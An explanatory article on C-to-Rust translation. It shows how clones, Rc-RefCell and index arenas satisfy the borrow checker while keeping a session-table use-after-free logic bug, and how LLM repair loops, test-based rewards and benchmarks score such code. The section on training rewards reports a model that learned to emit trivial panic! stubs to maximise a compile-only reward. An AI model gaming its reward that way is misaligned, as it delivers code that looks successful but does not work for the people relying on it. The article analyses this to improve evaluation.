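# Clones, Rc-RefCell and index arenas in Rust translated from C

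## What the borrow checker guarantees, and three ways to satisfy it without changing a C design

Much of the world's system software is written in C, where programs access memory through pointers, which are plain memory addresses. After a program frees a piece of memory, C relies on the programmer not to use any remaining pointers to that memory. Rust is a newer language for the same kind of work, and its compiler rejects ordinary code that could use such a pointer. This is the main reason people translate C programs to Rust, by hand, with rule-based tools and increasingly with language models.

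A translation can satisfy the Rust compiler and still keep the design of the C program. C programs are full of aliasing (two or more pointers leading to the same data), and they change the data through any of those pointers. Rust restricts this. A translator can get round the restriction by copying the data, by moving the checks to run time with the library types Rc and RefCell, or by storing array positions where C had pointers. The resulting code compiles and is free of a whole class of C errors, but it can still do the wrong thing in ways the compiler does not check.

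### Ownership and borrowing

*What Is Ownership*, a chapter of Rust's official textbook, opens with three rules: every value has an owner, it has only one owner at a time, and Rust drops the value when the owner goes out of scope. Dropping a value frees its memory, so the programmer never calls a "free" function. Assigning a value to another variable moves ownership to that variable.

```rust
let a = String::from("ann");
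let b = a;          // b owns the string now
println!("{a}");    // error E0382: a has lost it
```

Brown University's *What Is Ownership?*, a reworked version of that chapter, explains that if both variables kept the string, both would free the same memory at the end. Writing `let b = a.clone()` removes the error because the clone is a second string with its own memory.

Code that only needs to look at a value, or to change it briefly, can borrow it through a reference. A shared reference, `&a`, allows reading, while a mutable reference, `&mut a`, allows writing too. The borrow checker is the part of the compiler that polices references, and it enforces two things. A reference must not outlive the value it leads to. And at any moment a value may have any number of shared references or a single mutable one, never both. Rust's *Error code E0499* documents the message for two mutable references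 at once:

```rust
let x = &mut i;
let y = &mut i;     // error E0499
*x = 1;
```

The code compiles without the last line, `*x = 1`, because a borrow ends where the program last uses the reference. *Item 15*, a chapter on the borrow checker from an online Rust book, shows several errors that disappear when the last use moves up a line.

*Safe, Flexible Aliasing with Deferred Borrows* (Fallin, 2020) describes two guarantees that the programmer gets in return for satisfying the borrow checker. The first is memory safety, which means that no reference dangles, so every access reaches valid memory. The second is unique mutability, which means that a mutable reference is the only way to reach its target for as long as the reference lasts. Unique mutability also rules out data races, in which two threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes.

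The borrow checker cannot determine whether `v[i]` and `v[j]` are different elements, so borrowing one element borrows the whole array. Fallin points to two C habits that conflict with the borrowing rules. Circular data structures would need references that outlive each other. A "secondary index", a second set of pointers into data that something else owns, would need mutable references alongside the owner's access. Secondary indexes are very common in C, and the program below contains a minimal example.

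### Undefined behaviour, unsafe code and panics

Reading memory after freeing it is undefined behaviour in C, which means there are no guarantees about the rest of the run. According to Brown University, a program with undefined behaviour may carry on without anyone noticing, crash at once, or carry on until an attacker finds the right input. In Rust, "safe" means free of undefined behaviour.

Some jobs need operations that the compiler cannot check, and Rust allows these in code marked `unsafe`. The Rust project's guide to unsafe code lists all of them: following a raw pointer (a C-style address without the borrow checker's guarantees), calling an unsafe function, implementing an unsafe trait, reading or writing a mutable global variable, and reading the fields of a union. According to Rust's *Behavior considered undefined*, a program must never cause undefined behaviour, inside an unsafe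 block or outside it, and marking code `unsafe` only makes the programmer responsible for avoiding it.

A panic is a different kind of failure. When a run-time check fails, Rust stops in a controlled way, by unwinding the thread or aborting the program. ANSSI's *Language guarantees*, from the French cybersecurity agency's guide to Rust, uses almost this pair of examples to separate the two:

```rust
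let p: *const i32 = std::ptr::null();
let n = unsafe { *p };           // undefined behaviour
let m = None::<i32>.unwrap();    // panic
```

A panic can still take a server down, but it does not corrupt memory. Rust's definition of safety is narrow in other ways too. The guide to unsafe code counts leaking memory, deadlocking and deleting the production database as safe.

### The session table in C

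The running example is a small table of login sessions. A linked list holds the records, and a global pointer, `current`, points to the session the program is serving.

```c
struct session {
    char user[32];
    int is_admin;
    struct session *next;
};
struct session *sessions, *current;

struct session *login(const char *user, int is_admin) {
    struct session *s = malloc(sizeof *s);
    snprintf(s->user, sizeof s->user, "%s", user);
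    s->is_admin = is_admin;
    s->next = sessions;
    return sessions = s;
}

void logout(const char *user) {
    for (struct session **p = &sessions; *p; p = &(*p)->next)
        if (strcmp((*p)->user, user) == 0) {
            struct session *old = *p;
            *p = old->next;
            free(old);
            return;
        }
}

int main(void) {
    current = login("ann", 0);
    logout("ann");
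    login("bo", 1);
    if (current->is_admin) puts("admin page");
}
```

Ann logs in as an ordinary user and becomes current. When she logs out, `logout` unlinks and frees her record, but no line resets `current`. Bo then logs in as an administrator. The last line follows a pointer to a record that no longer exists.

MITRE's *CWE-416*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this error use after free and describes what typically happens next. The program allocates the memory again, and the old pointer now points into the new data. A null check before the last line would not help, because `free` does not set `current` to null. Even reading the value of a pointer to freed memory is undefined behavior under the C standard, as SEI's *MEM30-C. Do not access freed memory* notes.

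In practice, the result depends on the allocator, the library code behind `malloc` and `free`. glibc's *Overview of Malloc* explains that `free` in the GNU C library puts the chunk of memory into a small per-thread cache, sorted by size, if there is room. The next `malloc` checks that cache first and takes a chunk if the size fits exactly. All session records have the same size, so Bo's record will almost certainly land at Ann's old address. The test then reads Bo's 1, and a request that began as Ann's gets the admin page.

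Without Bo's login, the bug is much harder to see. The cache stores its list pointers at the front of the freed chunk, where the user name was. The `is_admin` field lies further back and would probably still hold Ann's 0, so a test that logs Ann out and then tries the admin page would pass. This behaviour isn't guaranteed, because another allocator may reuse memory in a different order, and an optimising compiler may assume that undefined behaviour never happens.

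### Three versions that compile

The tool c2rust, which *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) uses as a first step, would keep the bug because it converts C to Rust construct by construct and preserves the C memory model. Global variables become mutable globals, pointer arithmetic stays, and functions become unsafe by default. After translation, `current` would still be a raw pointer to freed memory.

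Safe Rust does not allow that, and the obvious replacement, a reference, fails to compile. The snippets from here on use local variables instead of C's globals, and a `Vec`, Rust's growable array, instead of the linked list, since the `next` pointer is unrelated to the bug.

```rust
#[derive(Clone)]
struct Session { user: String, is_admin: bool }

fn session(user: &str, is_admin: bool) -> Session {
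    Session { user: user.to_string(), is_admin }
}

let mut sessions = vec![session("ann", false)];
let current = &sessions[0];
sessions.retain(|s| s.user != "ann");    // error E0502
println!("{}", current.is_admin);
```

The borrow checker has found the bug, but its message is about a conflicting borrow of `sessions`. The same message would appear if someone other than Ann logged out, or if Bo logged in. Translators, human or automatic, have reasons to make whatever change removes the message.

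The shortest fix is a clone.

```rust
let mut sessions = vec![session("ann", false)];
let current = sessions[0].clone();
sessions.retain(|s| s.user != "ann");
sessions.push(session("bo", true));
println!("{}", current.is_admin);        // false
```

`current` is now a private copy of Ann's record as it was when copied, so the program prints false and keeps serving a session that has ended.

With Rc-RefCell, the list and `current` share one record. Rc is a handle that counts the handles to a value and frees the value when the last one is dropped. RefCell wraps a value, enforces the shared-or-mutable rule at run time, and panics on a violation.

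```rust
let mut sessions = vec![Rc::new(RefCell::new(session("ann", false)))];
let current = Rc::clone(&sessions[0]);
sessions.retain(|s| s.borrow().user != "ann");
sessions.push(Rc::new(RefCell::new(session("bo", true))));
println!("{}", current.borrow().is_admin);    // false
```

This also prints `false`, but for a different reason. Ann's original record is still in memory because `current` holds a handle to it. Despite its name, `Rc::clone` copies only the handle.

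In an index arena, an array owns all the records and `current` is a number.

```rust
let mut slots = vec![Some(session("ann", false))];
let current = 0;
slots[0] = None;                              // Ann logs out
let free = slots.iter().position(|s| s.is_none()).unwrap();
slots[free] = Some(session("bo", true));      // Bo logs in
println!("{}", slots[current].as_ref().unwrap().is_admin);   // true
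```

Bo's record goes into the free slot, slot 0, and the program prints true. Ann's request gets the admin page, as it probably would in C. If Bo had not logged in, the slot would have been empty and `unwrap` would have panicked.

None of the three versions contains the word `unsafe`. *Item 15* has a closely parallel example, a guest register with lookup by name. Its removal function does not update the lookup. After Alice leaves, the version with indices returns Bob's record for Alice and Charlie's for Bob. The Rc-RefCell version returns the right record for every name, including Alice's, which should no longer be found.

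C doesn't define a result for this input, so comparing against the C program can't show which of the three answers is correct. *Syzygy* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that translates C to Rust with a language model and tests the result against the original. The paper acknowledges that equivalence and memory safety can conflict on such inputs. It puts safety first and accepts that the Rust program may behave differently on them, for example by panicking.

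### Memory safety and logical validity

All three versions are memory-safe. Every access reaches live memory that holds a valid `Session`, even in the index version, which makes the same mistake as C. Logical validity can still fail, meaning that the object a program reaches may no longer be the one the programmer intended.

Fallin calls array positions used this way "pseudo-pointers" and defines logical memory safety for them as the requirement that each access reach the same object that the reference originally stood for. The index version fails this requirement. The Rc-RefCell version meets it, because `current` still leads to Ann's original record, even though the program has logged Ann out. So the definition is a little too weak for programs like this one. It should also require that the object is still in use as far as the program is concerned. Using an object that the program has already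 disposed of, without accessing invalid memory, is a logical use-after-free. The borrow checker cannot detect this because nothing in the type `Session` records what "logged in" means.

How much harm a stale index (one that has outlived its object) does depends on the program. In *A Star is Reborn*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), who rewrote the engine of the PHP 5.0.0 interpreter in safe Rust, contrast an image parser, where a wrong value may only produce a wrong pixel, with an interpreter, where it may expose somebody's secret. In their example, based on a real use-after-free in the C engine, a crafted cookie leaves one field of a PHP array referring to a value that the interpreter has already reclaimed. In a straightforward Rust port that keeps values in an indexed container, the field would hold a stale index. The script then creates a string containing its database key, the container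 reuses the slot for that string, and the script prints the field, now containing the key, back to the visitor.

Li and colleagues also collected 173 historical memory vulnerabilities that affect that version of PHP, 55 of them use-after-free bugs. They concluded that at least 56 of the 173, nearly a third, involve logical violations that safe Rust alone does not prevent. They based this figure on the bugs' failure patterns, not on running exploits against a naive port. The share may well be lower for other kinds of program, because an interpreter keeps other people's data in its own structures. Their rewrite, built around an explicit model of what each operation may access, handled all 173 safely.

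Clones, Rc-RefCell and indices are also ordinary Rust. *Item 15* recommends cloning for small data that never changes, and Rc with RefCell for interconnected structures. According to a planning page of the Rust project, many applications pass widely used context around in reference-counted values. Fallin treats indices as a common way to build graphs. Chen, Coughlin and Bond (2026), whose tool *&inator* picks Rust types for C declarations, state that using Rc-RefCell for every pointer is enough to implement any C interface in safe Rust, if one accepts possible panics and memory leaks. Their example, a linked list with a second pointer into its middle, has nearly the same shape as the session table, and the tool chooses Rc-RefCell for the link between nodes.

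Finding one of these patterns in a translation does not by itself show that the translation is wrong. A clone is right for an audit log that should show Ann's rights at the time of login. An Rc handle is right if a session should last until its final request has finished, and plain indices are fine in a table whose entries are never removed. Each of these choices follows from a decision about what should happen to the second pointer when the session ends. The C program contains no such decision for `current`, and all three translations compile without one.

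## Why compiler errors and scoring rules favour these patterns

Most systems that translate C to Rust with a language model work in a loop. The model writes a translation, the compiler checks it, and the system sends any error messages back to the model to correct. Once the program compiles, the system runs tests and sends back the failures in the same way. The loop ends when the tests pass or the attempts run out. The resulting program can contain a clone, a RefCell or an index even though nobody decided that it should share its data that way.

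### The session table in a repair loop

Suppose the model's first draft sets `current` with a plain assignment, as the C code does. The fragment leaves out Bo's login.

```rust
let mut sessions = vec![session("ann", false)];
let current = sessions[0];
sessions.retain(|s| s.user != "ann");
println!("{}", current.is_admin);
```

In Rust the second line would move Ann's record out of the vector, which the compiler does not allow. Its message comes with two suggestions, shown here without line numbers:

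```text
error[E0507]: cannot move out of index of `Vec<Session>`
help: consider borrowing here
        let current = &sessions[0];
help: consider cloning the value if the performance cost is acceptable
        let current = sessions[0].clone();
```

If the model borrows, the next round produces the error from the previous section:

```text
error[E0502]: cannot borrow `sessions` as mutable because it is
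              also borrowed as immutable
    let current = &sessions[0];
                   -------- immutable borrow occurs here
    sessions.retain(|s| s.user != "ann");
    ^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^ mutable borrow occurs here
    println!("{}", current.is_admin);
                   ---------------- immutable borrow later used here
```

If the model clones the value, the program compiles and the loop moves on to the tests. The help text gives performance as the only reason for caution and does not mention that later changes to the original do not reach the copy. For a login session, this matters much more than the time it takes to copy a name.

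The E0502 message has no suggested fix, so the model has to find its own. Adding `.clone()` changes one of the four lines. Storing the number 0 and writing `sessions[current]` later changes two. Rc-RefCell changes all four, because the vector has a new type and every access needs a `borrow()`. Each of these edits follows from the lines shown in the message. The remaining option is to decide what should happen to `current` when its session ends and make `logout` do it, but nothing in the message suggests this. Many systems also translate one function at a time, starting with the functions that others call, so `logout` is already finished when `main` fails to compile, and a repair of `main` will normally leave it unchanged.

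A borrow error is also weak evidence of a bug. *Partial Borrows in Rust* (Pak, Willie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the text editor Helix, whose method `current` fetches the active pane and the document in it. Because `current` takes `&mut self`, the compiler treats the whole editor as borrowed for as long as the caller uses the results. It therefore refuses a second mutable borrow to look up a clipboard register. `current` never touches the registers and the program is safe, but the compiler rejects it because it checks each call against the function's signature without looking at the body. After several attempts to work around such errors, Helix's developers replaced the methods with macros.

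The compiler's messages look much the same for the false alarm in Helix and the real bug in the session table. Someone who treats borrow errors as obstacles to get around will often be right. The alternatives can also take a lot of work. Pak and colleagues describe splitting a struct into smaller ones as a non-local change, since the programmer has to move fields and methods and then update the constructors and accesses that depend on them. Cloning a field is a smaller change, but the program must then copy any modifications back to the original. The type system does not catch the mistake if the programmer forgets that step or an early return skips it.

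### What counts as a successful repair

*SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) tested a repair loop with six language models on 2,653 C programs, all solutions to competitive programming problems. The model first gets up to five rounds to fix errors using only the compiler's messages. If errors remain, the system switches to guided repair, which uses instructions the team wrote for eight frequent errors, including E0499 and E0502. A guided prompt explains the Rust rule that the code broke and shows examples of wrong code next to corrected code.

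Guided repair removed 74.2% of borrow-checker errors on average across the six models. With GPT-4o, the best of them, the whole pipeline raised the share of programs passing all their tests from 54% to 80%. These models are old, and current ones would presumably do better.

The 74.2% is the share of targeted errors that were eliminated. A clone, a RefCell and a careful redesign each count as one repaired error, and Farrukh and colleagues do not break the figure down by type of edit. GPT-4o got 522 of 558 failed programs to compile, but only 43.4% of the programs that compiled passed their tests. For Llama 3, the pass rate was 14.1%. The researchers' explanation is that models can follow the compiler's feedback without preserving what the program was meant to do.

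All three session tables compile, so SafeTrans would pass them straight to testing. If no test logs Ann out and then uses `current`, all three count as successful translations. The programs in this experiment would rarely contain such a bug. Farrukh and colleagues ran a verification tool over the C originals and found 10,375 flaws, nearly nine in ten of them buffer overflows, array-bounds violations or arithmetic overflows. Only 47 were dereferences of invalid pointers, the listed category closest to the session bug.

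A worked example for a compiler error can lead a model to a better repair. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (Dehghan, Sun et al., 2025) describes Rustine, a system that gives a cheap model eight attempts at a piece of code, then hands the code to a reasoning model with a worked example for the specific error code. In one library, the translation needed mutable references to three rows of the same array, and the compiler reported E0499. The worked example used `split_at_mut`, which divides an array into non-overlapping parts. The model applied it to the three rows and the code compiled. Cloning the rows would also have satisfied the compiler, but the library writes its results into those rows, so the results would have ended up in the copies instead of the original array.

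This works because the three rows are separate. `current` and the session list refer to the same record, so no way of splitting the data would help there.

Rustine's output also includes a check that moved to run time and failed there. In the translated game *robotfindskitten*, a lock (Rust's `Mutex`) protected the global variable `robot`. One function held the lock while calling other functions that also needed it, so the program hung. A developer fixed this by releasing the lock earlier. A `Mutex` does for threads roughly what `RefCell` does within one thread, except that a conflicting access usually waits instead of panicking.

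### What a training reward pays for

A repair loop affects one translation at a time. Reinforcement learning could affect every translation that a model writes, because it trains the model to produce more of whatever earned a high reward. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, trained a small open model this way for their system DepTrans. Their reward is the sum of two terms with equal weight:

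```text
reward = 1 / (1 + number of compiler errors) + alignment
```

For single functions with tests, alignment is the share of tests that the translation passes. For code from larger repositories that the researchers could not run during training, alignment is the CodeBLEU score, which measures similarity to a reference translation. The reward has a maximum of 2 and includes no term for clones, RefCells, indices or even unsafe code.

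The session table's score depends on where the tests come from. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, have a language model write five test inputs for each C function, run the C code on them, and record its outputs as the correct answers. Suppose someone built a suite of ten tests for the session table like this. If one of them is the run from the previous section, the recorded answer will almost certainly be "admin page". The DepTrans formula then gives these rewards:

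| Candidate | No test uses `current` after logout | One test in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| Draft with one borrow error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Function that only calls `panic!` | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clone | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Rc-RefCell | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Index arena | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Redesign that clears `current` at logout | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The draft gets no marks for its tests because it cannot run. It scores less than a function that does nothing, and adding `.clone()` quadruples or nearly quadruples its reward. In the right-hand column, the only translation with full marks is the one that gives Bo's rights to Ann's request.

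The training method, GRPO, amplifies these small differences. It samples several outputs for the same input, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If a group consisted of the clone, Rc-RefCell and index versions and all three earned 2.0, training would not favour any of them. If the index version earned 2.0 and the other two earned 1.9, the index version would be 1.4 standard deviations above the average and the others 0.7 below it. A difference of one test in ten would therefore push the model strongly towards the index version, which has the C program's bug.

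CodeBLEU would rank the versions by how closely they resemble the reference. If the reference used Rc-RefCell, the Rc-RefCell version would probably score highest, whether or not it suited the program.

Luo and colleagues use a harsher rule for the part of their reward based on running the code. A translation gets −1 if it does not compile or passes no test, and otherwise gets the share of tests passed. With five tests, including the logout run, the clone and Rc-RefCell versions would get 0.8 and the index version would get 1. Another part of the reward comes from a model that scores the reasoning behind a translation. They trained this model on values from an earlier search, which also came from passing or failing tests, so its training included no separate judgement of ownership.

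Code translation models have learned to exploit their rewards. Feng and colleagues trained one variant with only the compiler term in its reward. On their benchmark, 97.9% of its translations compiled but none were correct, because the model had learned to write trivial code such as a bare `panic!`. For the variant trained with both reward terms, 60.7% of translations compiled and 43.5% were correct.

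No published training run seems to show a model learning to clone, use RefCell or substitute indices because of its reward, so the link is inferred from the scoring rules. Removing a borrow error raises the reward a lot, the three patterns are easy ways to remove one, and a redesign that takes more work usually earns the same reward. Training should therefore make the patterns more common, unless the tests catch the damage they do. A test that changes a record through one pointer and reads it through another would lower the reward for a careless clone. Counting the patterns in a model's output before and after training would show whether they became more common in that model.

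### Counting pointers, unsafe code and warnings

Published comparisons of translators often count features that are rare in good Rust. Dehghan and colleagues count raw pointers, pointer arithmetic and unsafe operations, and separately report the share of test assertions that pass. Their 23 C programs, the largest with 13,200 lines, contain 4,080 raw pointer declarations and 2,045 dereferences. Rustine's translations contain 198 declarations and 126 dereferences.

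Pointer arithmetic fell less, from 452 cases in C to 253 in the finished Rust. Rustine removes most of it before translation by rewriting the C code to replace moving pointers with an array and an index. For example, it turns the expression `*w++` into `w[w_idx]`, with `w_idx += 1` on its own line. This left 14 cases, but the language model then added new ones during translation, mainly where the code deals with C libraries or strings. Without the rewriting step, the translations had 83% more pointer arithmetic on average.

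Replacing pointers with indices is an improvement for `w_idx`, which steps through a single buffer, because Rust checks every access against the buffer's bounds. But the session table's `current` stands for a particular person's session, and a bounds check doesn't verify that slot 0 still belongs to Ann. Rustine's metrics treat both as integers. All three session tables score zero on raw pointers, pointer arithmetic and unsafe operations, which is the best possible score and the same one a redesign would get.

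A lower count of unsafe code can also hide a remaining risk. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues, 2026) compares translations of seven GNU command-line programs, including `cat` and `tail`. C2Rust translated them by rule, C2SaferRust used a language model to clean up C2Rust's output, and TranslationGym translated them directly with a language model. A version by human developers served as the baseline. In one function, C2SaferRust removed `unsafe` from the signature, although the function still reads memory through a raw pointer that its caller supplies. A bad pointer would still cause undefined behaviour, but callers no longer get a warning.

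TranslationGym's code looked closer to the human version, with no statistically significant difference in overall warnings. But it also introduced panics. Its function for resizing memory panics if the allocation fails or the requested size is zero, although according to a comment just above the zero case, the function should return `None` there. Tadesse and colleagues recommend returning an error that the caller can handle.

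They looked for such problems with Clippy, Rust's standard tool for flagging suspicious code, and with GPT-4o. Clippy reported no panic risks in any of the four versions, while GPT-4o reported a substantial number, including some in the human-written code. GPT-4o's warnings are unconfirmed leads, and it sometimes ignored the categories it was given. Clippy reported none partly because its rules against `unwrap` and `panic!` belong to an optional group, "restriction", which is off by default and which Dehghan and colleagues also leave out of their scores. A default run would not warn that the index version of the session table can panic at `unwrap`, or that a conflicting `borrow()` can panic in the Rc-RefCell version.

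### An ownership score given by people

One recent benchmark does judge how a translation handles ownership. TRACTOR is a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, to translate C to safe Rust automatically, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the translators. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tests measure correctness, safety, performance and idiomaticity, meaning how far the code follows Rust's conventions. The idiomaticity score combines automatic counts of linter warnings with a manual rubric, because those counts alone do not match human judgements of quality well.

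The rubric has six dimensions with five levels each. These are the parts of the ownership dimension that concern copying and sharing:

| Level | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Clones everywhere to satisfy the borrow checker; RefCell or a lock at the first sign of sharing |
| 2 | Some clones justified, others reflexive; RefCell and similar types without a stated invariant |
| 3 | Borrowing preferred to cloning; RefCell only with a comment that justifies it |
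| 4 | No defensive clones; RefCell as a deliberate, documented choice |
| 5 | Ownership restructured to fit the problem; little shared state |

Evaluators first read the C code and agree on how a skilled Rust developer would translate it. Then they score the translation independently, write down specific observations for each score, and discuss any large disagreements. Under the rubric, only pervasive or reflexive cloning is a fault. This makes it much fairer than counting `.clone()` calls, though it depends on evaluators who can tell why a clone is there.

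The rubric's ownership dimension does not mention index arenas. The closest entries are under error handling, which marks down `unwrap` in normal code and special numbers such as `usize::MAX` used to mean "nothing", and under control flow, which marks down loops that count through an array by position. A translation could avoid all of these and still store a bare integer wherever the C program had a pointer.

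Under the ownership criteria, the clone version of the session table would probably score near the middle, since it has only one clone. The Rc-RefCell version would get a 1 or a 2, because it wraps the record at the first sign of sharing, with no stated reason. The index version shows none of the listed faults, so by those alone it would get the best ownership score of the three, even though it lets Ann's request into the admin page. An experienced evaluator could still mark it down, since the dimension as a whole is about whether the code works with ownership or around it.

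The benchmark's tests would not reliably correct this. Okhravi and colleagues treat the compiled C program's output as the right answer, even when it results from undefined behaviour, as long as it is consistent. Their test tool skips any test marked as involving undefined behaviour, so the session run does not affect the score if it has this mark. If nobody noticed the bug, the expected output is "admin page", and only the index version passes.

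Evaluators assess the handling of undefined behaviour separately and informally. Okhravi and colleagues rank silently changing the program's behaviour as the worst outcome and preserving the C behaviour as better. They describe explicit error handling as a competing approach and leave open which is best. The clone and Rc-RefCell versions both keep Ann out of the admin page without reporting an error, so they might do badly on this assessment too.

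## Finding where a translation kept C's shared pointers

Listing the C pointers that could cause trouble and finding what replaced each one in the Rust is quicker than searching the translation for `clone`, `RefCell` and `usize`. Ordinary Rust uses all three, so the search returns far too many matches.

### The pointer inventory

The pointers to list are the long-lived ones, which sit in global variables, static locals, struct fields and arrays. Parameters and ordinary local variables can stay off the list unless a function stores their value somewhere that outlasts the call. For each pointer, the reviewer notes who owns the object it leads to, who else holds a pointer to that object, who writes through the pointer and what frees the object. The session program has three entries:

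| C pointer | Owner of the record | Other holders | Who writes through it | What frees the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sessions` | `sessions` itself | `current`, if it points to the first record | `logout`, only to the `next` field | `logout` |
| `next` in each record | That `next` field | `current`, if it points to the following record | `logout`, only to the `next` field | `logout` |
| `current` | `sessions` or a `next` field | The list | Nobody | `logout`, which leaves `current` unchanged |

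The owner is the pointer that the program follows when it frees the object. Here it is the list's pointer, because `logout` reaches the record through the list and frees it. `login` alone doesn't show this, because it ends with `return sessions = s`, which gives the new record's address to both the list and the caller, and `main` stores it in `current`. The bug is already visible in the bottom right cell.

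Zhang, David and colleagues (2023), in *Ownership guided C to Rust translation*, describe the same difficulty in automatic analysis, where a tool that ignores aliasing can mark two pointers as owners of the same object. Their tool Crown, which works on c2rust's output, avoids this by letting a pointer inside a structure own its target only if the pointer leading to the structure is also an owner. This rule excludes some arrangements that Rust would accept, but it means Crown doesn't have to work out which pointers alias. Crown can analyse half a million lines in less than ten seconds. It infers whether each pointer owns its target, whether the program writes through it and whether it leads to an array, so its results could serve as a first draft of the owner and writer columns.

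The column of other holders is the hardest to fill because any function may have kept a copy of the address. Syzygy, the translator by Shetty and colleagues, records aliasing while the C program runs. This finds real cases, but only those that occur in the recorded runs.

### Marking the Rust counterparts

The next step is to find each pointer's counterpart in the Rust code and label it as a reference, an owned value, a clone, an Rc-RefCell or an index. Pointers with no counterpart need a separate label.

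| C pointer | Clone version | Rc-RefCell version | Index version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sessions` | Owned value | Owned array of Rc-RefCell handles | Owned value |
| `next` | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| `current` | Clone | Rc-RefCell | Index |

The `next` pointers are gone because a `Vec` keeps its elements in order without them. *Translating C To Rust* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how students translate C, calls this elision. The compiler has already checked the lifetimes of references and owned values, so the reviewer can concentrate on the last row.

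*From C to Idiomatic Rust* sorts globals by how the program uses them. A global that never changes can become a constant, a single changing number can become an atomic, and other shared, changing data needs a `Mutex`. In a complete translation that keeps C's globals, `current` could therefore become a `Mutex<Option<usize>>`. The right mark would still be "index", because the lock controls who may change the number but doesn't keep it in step with the session.

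### Signs in the code

A reviewer with too much C to list, or none at all, has to start from the Rust side. The most important sign of a bad clone is a later write to either copy:

```rust
let mut s = sessions[0].clone();
s.is_admin = true;          // the table still says false
```

Searching the text for `.clone()` doesn't separate copies of a session from copies of an Rc handle, because the calls look the same. Deleting `#[derive(Clone)]` from `Session` and compiling works better, because the compiler then reports the places where the program copies a session and ignores those where it only copies a handle. For each reported copy, the reviewer checks whether the original and the copy both stay in use and whether anything changes either of them. Some copies have causes other than a compiler error. *Scylla* (2024) reports that its rule-based translator has to insert some because a C array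 that starts on the stack may later need to move to the heap.

Signs of Rc-RefCell include a struct with most of its fields wrapped, or the same `Rc<RefCell<...>>` in nearly every function signature. The rubric of Okhravi and colleagues marks code down for using RefCell as soon as sharing appears, but wrapped fields can also be a careful choice, as in the red-black tree below.

Index arenas are easiest to recognise by their field names. Fields like `current: usize`, `parent_idx` or `owner: Option<usize>` hold integers, but their names refer to objects. Integers that only mark a position in a buffer are usually harmless. One test is whether sorting the array between two uses of the integer would change what it refers to. After a sort, `current` would refer to a different session, while a buffer position would still be the same position.

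These fields often come with one large array that the program passes to every function:

```rust
fn serve(slots: &mut Vec<Option<Session>>, who: usize)
```

The sign to look for is a shared array combined with bare integers. Passing a large object around is not suspicious by itself. Eleven participants in the study by Li and colleagues collected C's global variables into a single struct and passed a reference to it, which is a sound way to remove mutable globals.

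### What Clippy finds and misses

Clippy has no lint for any of these patterns as such. Several of its lints cover parts of them:

| Lint | On by default | What it reports | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `redundant_clone` | No | A copy whose original the program never uses again | Copies whose originals stay in use |
| `clone_on_ref_ptr` | No | `.clone()` on an Rc handle, with advice to write `Rc::clone` | Handles that keep an object alive too long |
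| `await_holding_refcell_ref` | Yes | A RefCell borrow held across an `await` in asynchronous code | Conflicting borrows in ordinary code |
| `disallowed_types` | Only with a list of types | Every use of a listed type | Whether the use is justified |
| `indexing_slicing` | No | Indexing that may panic | A valid index that leads to the wrong object |
| `needless_range_loop` | Yes | Loops that count through an array by position | Indices stored in variables and fields |

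The `redundant_clone` lint misses the dangerous clones because it does not report a clone whose original is still in use, which is the only case where the two can get out of sync. `clone_on_ref_ptr` helps more. Once the code uses the form it suggests, `Rc::clone` marks the shared handles and nearly every remaining `.clone()` is a real copy.

For RefCell, a line in the configuration file `clippy.toml` produces a complete list of uses:

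```toml
disallowed-types = ["std::cell::RefCell"]
```

The default lints don't flag `current` in any of the three session tables. With `indexing_slicing` enabled, Clippy flags `slots[current]` in the index version, but it also flags `sessions[0]` in the other two. Changing the access to `slots.get(current)` removes the warning but still returns Bo's record.

### Telling forced sharing from habit

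The inventory answers part of this question directly. If a pointer has no other holders, its Rust counterpart doesn't need an Rc. If nobody writes to the object once it is shared, it doesn't need a RefCell. Nobody changes a session record after login except to relink the list, and the `Vec` has made that unnecessary. So the RefCell in the session table can go:

```rust
let mut sessions = vec![Rc::new(session("ann", false))];
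let current = Rc::clone(&sessions[0]);
sessions.retain(|s| s.user != "ann");
println!("{}", current.is_admin);        // false
```

This compiles, behaves as before and can no longer panic over a conflicting borrow. The `Rc` can't be removed too, because the program uses `current` after the list has dropped the record, and a plain reference would bring back the borrow error. The program will need this sharing unless it stops serving sessions that have logged out.

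The same experiment works on a larger program, one field at a time. The reviewer removes a wrapper, compiles and reads the errors. If the only errors are about leftover `borrow()` calls, the wrapper was unnecessary. An error from the borrow checker is less conclusive, because it may be a false alarm like the one in Helix.

Chen and colleagues examined a red-black tree, a kind of balanced search tree, whose nodes really do share data but whose function signatures use a heavier type than they need. The tree's interface in CRUST-Bench, a collection of C programs with hand-written Rust interfaces, uses `Rc<RefCell<Node>>` for every parameter that was a node pointer in C. The team's tool, &inator, found that `&Node` or `Rc<Node>` is enough for all of them if the cells go around the fields inside the node instead. The researchers had also used `Rc<RefCell<...>>` for many of these parameters when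 they translated the tree by hand, before looking at the tool's answer.

&inator's version puts every field of the node in a cell, and no one found a correct interface with less overhead. Some of those cells may not need to be `RefCell`s. A field that holds a small value, such as a number, can use Rust's simpler `Cell`, which copies values in and out without borrowing and so has no borrow check that could fail.

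### How often aliasing rules out plain references

*Aliasing Limits on Translating C to Safe Rust* (Emre, Boyland and colleagues, 2023) provides the most thorough measurement. It builds on Laertes, an earlier tool that turns the raw pointers in c2rust's output into references, compiles the result, and uses the compiler's errors to decide which references must become owning types or raw pointers again. Laertes could attempt only a small share of pointers, because most were also used in other ways that safe references don't allow, such as pointer arithmetic or unchecked casts.

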